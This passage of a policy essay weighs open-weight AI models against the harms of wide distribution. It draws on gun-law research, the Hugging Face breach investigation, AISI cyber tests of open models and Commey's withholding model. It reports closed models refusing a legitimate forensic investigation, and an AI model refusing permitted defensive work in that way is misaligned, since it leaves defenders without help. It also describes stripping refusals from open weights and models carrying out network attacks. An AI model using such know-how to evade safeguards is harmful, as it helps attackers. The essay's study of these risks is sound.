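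On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The draft doesn't cover access through websites and apps, so foreigners could still send questions to a Chinese company's servers even if Beijing stopped that company from publishing a new model's weights. Someone hiding from surveillance would need the weights instead. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) reads the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. Chinese open releases continued into November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro.

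Rivalry between governments gives holders some protection. An American who fears the US government can use a Chinese model, and a Chinese dissident can use an American one, as long as the foreign government lets its companies keep publishing models.

A public institution could also pay for open models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its weights, training data and code. Outsiders can search the data for poisoned text, and another institution with a supercomputer could repeat the training. Apertus was well behind the frontier, and a successor depends on Swiss public funding, but it would suit the civil servant who wants to check what her model has learned.

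## What wide distribution costs other people

When a tool is widely distributed as protection against a tyrant, some of the harm falls on people other than those who wanted it distributed. A bystander can die in a shootout, and patients can suffer when criminals shut down a hospital's computers. These harms occur every year, whereas the protection matters only if a tyrant appears, so the case for wide distribution depends on how large the harms are.

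### Three kinds of harm

Critics of both comparisons point out that encryption can hide wrongdoing but injures no one itself, that a gun injures only people within range, and that a capable AI model may help with attacks at a distance and on a large scale. Ransomware is a partial exception, because criminals use encryption to lock a company's files and then demand money for the key, but they have to break into the company's computers first.

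The deadliest mass shooting by one person in American history killed 60 people in Las Vegas in 2017, and the gunman had to be there. Someone who uses an AI model to find a flaw in a popular program can attack thousands of companies that run it, perhaps from a country whose police will not arrest him. A single release of a virus could be enough to harm many people, because a virus spreads by itself.

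The more harm a tool does, the more it has to reduce the risk of tyranny to be worth distributing. Suppose a tyranny would kill a million people. Counting only lives, if distributing the tool causes 100 deaths a year, it has to lower the yearly chance of tyranny by at least 0.01 percentage points. If it causes 10,000 deaths a year, it has to lower that chance by at least one percentage point, which may be more than the total yearly risk in a stable democracy.

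Wide distribution may also harm people who don't benefit from it. American guns mostly endanger other Americans, who would share any protection the guns gave against an American tyrant. But an open-weight model that Americans value as a check on tyranny could help a criminal attack a clinic in Kenya, whose patients gain little from a freer United States.

Many defenders of guns and of open models reply that the good people who have them outweigh the bad. Wroe compared this claim to the saying about the good guy with a gun. Researchers have spent thirty years testing the claim for guns.

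### Right-to-carry laws

Most of this research is about right-to-carry laws, also called shall-issue laws, which require officials to issue a concealed-handgun permit to anyone who meets basic conditions, such as having no criminal record. Lott and Mustard (1996), in *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns*, argued that these laws protect even people without guns, because a robber can't see who is carrying one and so has to fear every possible victim.

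Lott and Mustard compared crime rates in American counties from 1977 to 1992, before and after states adopted right-to-carry laws, and allowed for other influences such as arrest rates. They estimated that if the remaining states had adopted them in 1992, the country would have had about 1,570 fewer murders and 4,177 fewer rapes a year. Lott (1997) put the reductions at 8 per cent for murder and 5 per cent for rape. Some criminals apparently switched to thefts where they were unlikely to meet the owner. Lott and Mustard also pointed out that permit holders seldom commit crimes. Florida issued 221,443 licences between October 1987 and April 1994, and licence holders committed 18 crimes involving guns in that time.

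Other researchers got different results from similar data. In 2003 Ian Ayres and John Donohue argued that the crack epidemic had distorted the comparison by raising crime in big cities in states that had not adopted the laws. In 2005 a committee of the National Research Council found that the estimates changed greatly with the choice of explanatory variables. Fifteen of its 16 members concluded that the evidence was too fragile to show whether the laws raised or lowered crime. The other member, James Q. Wilson, thought there was evidence that the laws reduced murder.

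Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017), in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime*, added data up to 2014 and used a method called synthetic control.

1. They took a state that had adopted a right-to-carry law, such as Texas.
2. They combined several other states into a weighted average whose crime rates had closely followed the Texan ones before the law.
3. They used this "synthetic" Texas to estimate what would have happened without the law, and compared it with the real Texas over the next ten years.
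4. They did the same for 33 states and averaged the results.

After ten years, violent crime was 13 to 15 per cent higher than in the synthetic states. Murder and property crime were higher too, but the differences were not statistically significant. Donohue and colleagues suggest several reasons. Permit holders may start or escalate fights, thieves steal their guns, criminals arm themselves in response, and all of this takes up police time. Permit holders also have few chances to stop a crime. In a five-year study of violent crimes in the United States, 99.2 per cent of victims did not use a gun to defend themselves.

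The method depends on how closely each synthetic version matches its state, and something other than the law could have pushed them apart after it passed. But newer research on a different change in the law supports the same conclusion. Parker, in *Guns in Public*, describes a July 2026 study of eleven states that stopped requiring a permit at all between 2015 and 2019. In the year after the change, violent crime rose by about 7 per cent and assaults with guns by about 12 per cent, compared with states that had not made the change. Assaults with other weapons did not change significantly, which suggests that guns, rather than a general rise in violence, caused the increase.

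Gun assaults began to rise after the laws passed but before they took effect. Parker thinks gun owners started carrying early, but something else may already have been increasing gun violence in those states. The states were less urban than average, so the effect might be different in Texas or Florida, which dropped their permit requirements later.

RAND, an American research organisation, has become more confident that right-to-carry laws do harm. Its *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) rated the evidence that they increase violent crime as "limited". RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) rated the evidence that they increase gun violence as "supportive", its highest rating. The last scheduled edition of RAND's review (RAND, 2026), published in January, covers 207 studies. According to Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research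 actually reveals*, it again rates the evidence as supportive, for increases in total homicides, gun homicides and violent crime.

Comparisons between states now mostly suggest that when more people carry guns in public, the harm outweighs the deterrence of criminals. In *Gun Safety*, Lott (2026) still argues otherwise, pointing to a fall in violent crime as more Americans carried guns. But national crime rates rise and fall for many reasons, so comparisons between states are better evidence about the effects of carry laws.

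### What crime figures show about tyranny

The carry-law studies estimate some of the harm from an armed citizenry, but not its value as a check on tyranny. RAND reviews effects on outcomes such as suicide, violent crime, mass shootings and hunting, but not on government oppression. Comparing Texas with other states could hardly reveal such an effect, because they all have the same federal government.

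The studies are also about carrying guns in public rather than owning them. Parker concludes that the new laws mostly led existing owners to carry their guns more often. Madison's militia did not depend on people carrying pistols in daily life. Someone who wants armed citizens as a check on government could therefore accept everything Donohue and his co-authors found and still support rifles at home, with strict limits on carrying.

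Keeping guns at home may also lead to more deaths by suicide. RAND reports that differences in household gun ownership are associated with 60 per cent of the variation in suicide rates between states. This correlation doesn't prove that guns cause all of that variation, but a suicide attempt is much more likely to be fatal with a gun. The comparisons between countries show no clear gain in political freedom to weigh against such deaths.

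These results are a poor guide to whether good users of AI will outweigh bad ones, because one good user of AI can protect more people than an armed bystander can. For example, a programmer who uses AI to find and fix a software flaw can protect everyone who installs the update.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which Coin Center cites, is a clear case of an open model helping a defender. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved through several internal groups of computers over a weekend.

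The investigators had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. Fortune (2026) reported that two closed models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused to help. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators used GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

Hugging Face advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) suggests giving identified investigators fuller access to closed models, or letting an organisation keep a vetted model that its developer never published. Either might have worked for Hugging Face, but somebody would have had to approve the company first. A small charity might not qualify, and a hostile government could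 press the provider to refuse.

The attacking models were OpenAI's own, with safeguards reduced for the test, so the break-in is not an example of criminals misusing open weights. It does show that a company can keep a model's weights private and still fail to protect other people from the model.

### Open models and attackers

GLM-5.2, the model that helped Hugging Face, was also the best open model at hacking when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need a security expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best closed models released four months earlier.

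AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack by themselves on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. A full-length attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model, at advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse but cost only $1.19, so an attacker could afford to try it on many more targets.

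A few weeks later, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks if someone gave it a way in. Their simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

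Safeguards would not reliably prevent such use, because people who have a model's weights can often remove its trained refusals. AISI therefore treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A hospital that fixes the flaws that closed models can find will be safer when open models can find them too, but a few months is a short time for an organisation with old computers and little money.

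Tests measure what a model can do, not what people have done with it. There are documented cases of misuse too:

- In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software in emails to government officials. It asked Alibaba's open model Qwen to write the commands for collecting files from their computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence.
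- In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported finding nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images of child sexual abuse that users of one dark-web forum had posted in a month. Offenders could make them with open image models on their own computers, where no company could notice.

The Ukrainian attack shows that an open model can help with spying, but the hackers could have written those commands themselves. The images are stronger evidence of harm, because the models let people with no special skill produce them in large numbers.

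Criminals misuse closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic discovered this because the model ran on its servers, and it closed the hackers' accounts. Nobody watches private copies of open models in this way. Much of their misuse probably goes undetected, so counting the known cases would not show which kind of model does more harm.

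### When withholding a model helps

Commey uses a mathematical model to work out when society is better off if a developer withholds its weights. Commey divides users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal an AI model or find a substitute. Opportunists attack only when it is easy. Defenders, such as the people who maintain software, protect others but may have trouble getting a comparable AI model.

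With Commey's starting values, withholding a model's weights delays defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop. Meanwhile, both groups look for a substitute, with a constant chance of finding one at any moment. Adversaries take 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, so after one year 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would have one. Publishing the weights would give everyone the model at once, so after a year it would add 39 percentage points to adversaries' access and 50 to defenders'.

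That alone doesn't justify publication. Opportunists would hardly ever find a substitute, so publication gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. The developer also can't take the weights back. To include these costs, suppose that adversaries could never find a substitute, and work out society's net loss from publishing the weights. Divide it by the harm adversaries would do if they had the model from the start, and call the result θ. In a simplified version of the model, withholding is better if adversaries find substitutes at a yearly rate below

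λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ),

where ρ is the rate at which the model discounts the future. Commey sets ρ at 0.35. If θ is 0.75, then λ* is 1.05 a year, which means an average search of about eleven months. Withholding is better if adversaries would need longer than that, and publishing is better if they would need less. If θ is 1 or more, for instance because opportunists would do enormous damage, withholding is better no matter how quickly adversaries find substitutes. If θ is zero or less, publishing is at least as good no matter how slowly they find them.

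The full version compares four policies. Commey first ranked them using the starting values, then tried 2,048 combinations of other values.

| Policy | Welfare with starting values | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders get the model first, then everyone | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Closed model | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

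The closed model did best when opportunists were very harmful and adversaries were slow to find substitutes. It was the best option in only 2.5 per cent of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2 per cent of those in the highest quarter. Safeguards on open weights were often worthwhile because they deterred some casual criminals, even though experts can remove them.

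Commey chose the values to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages are not the chances that each policy is right. The closed model won 32.3 per cent of the combinations when the ranges were wider and 7.7 per cent when they were narrower. Commey's model is useful for showing what someone would have to measure, such as how long a criminal group takes to find a substitute and how quickly a defender with access can produce a working repair.

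### How the model treats tyranny

Commey's model does not count protection from tyranny separately. It has a term, initially set to zero, for one-time losses from keeping an AI model closed. These could include a break-in at the provider or "political capture", meaning that someone gains political control of the provider. It includes privacy and local control in the general benefits of each policy, along with unrelated benefits such as competition.

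When the term for one-time losses is not zero, it affects the results considerably. The closed model came out ahead in 25.8 per cent of the combinations when the term was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in only 12.7 per cent when it was in the highest quarter. Someone who thinks closed AI makes tyranny much more likely could choose an even higher value, but would need evidence for it.

A harder problem is that Commey's model ranks policies by how well they serve society as a whole, while people who want open weights as a check on tyranny worry about a government that has stopped caring about that. Zimmermann's warning about wiretapping also applies to powers to withhold AI models, because a later government could abuse them. Commey's model does not include a change of government.

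Commey considers a hostile state that already has an equally good model, as a tyrant with a well-funded AI programme would. Withholding another model then does not reduce what the state can do. Publishing it with safeguards is better if the yearly gains to defenders and other users, minus the extra misuse, are greater than ρ times the one-time loss from being unable to recall it. If ρ is 0.35 and that loss is 10 units, the net gains must exceed 3.5 units a year. But the defenders in this calculation reduce harm by protecting things like software and computer networks. A dissident would gain only from what she could do with the model against a state that has one at least as good.
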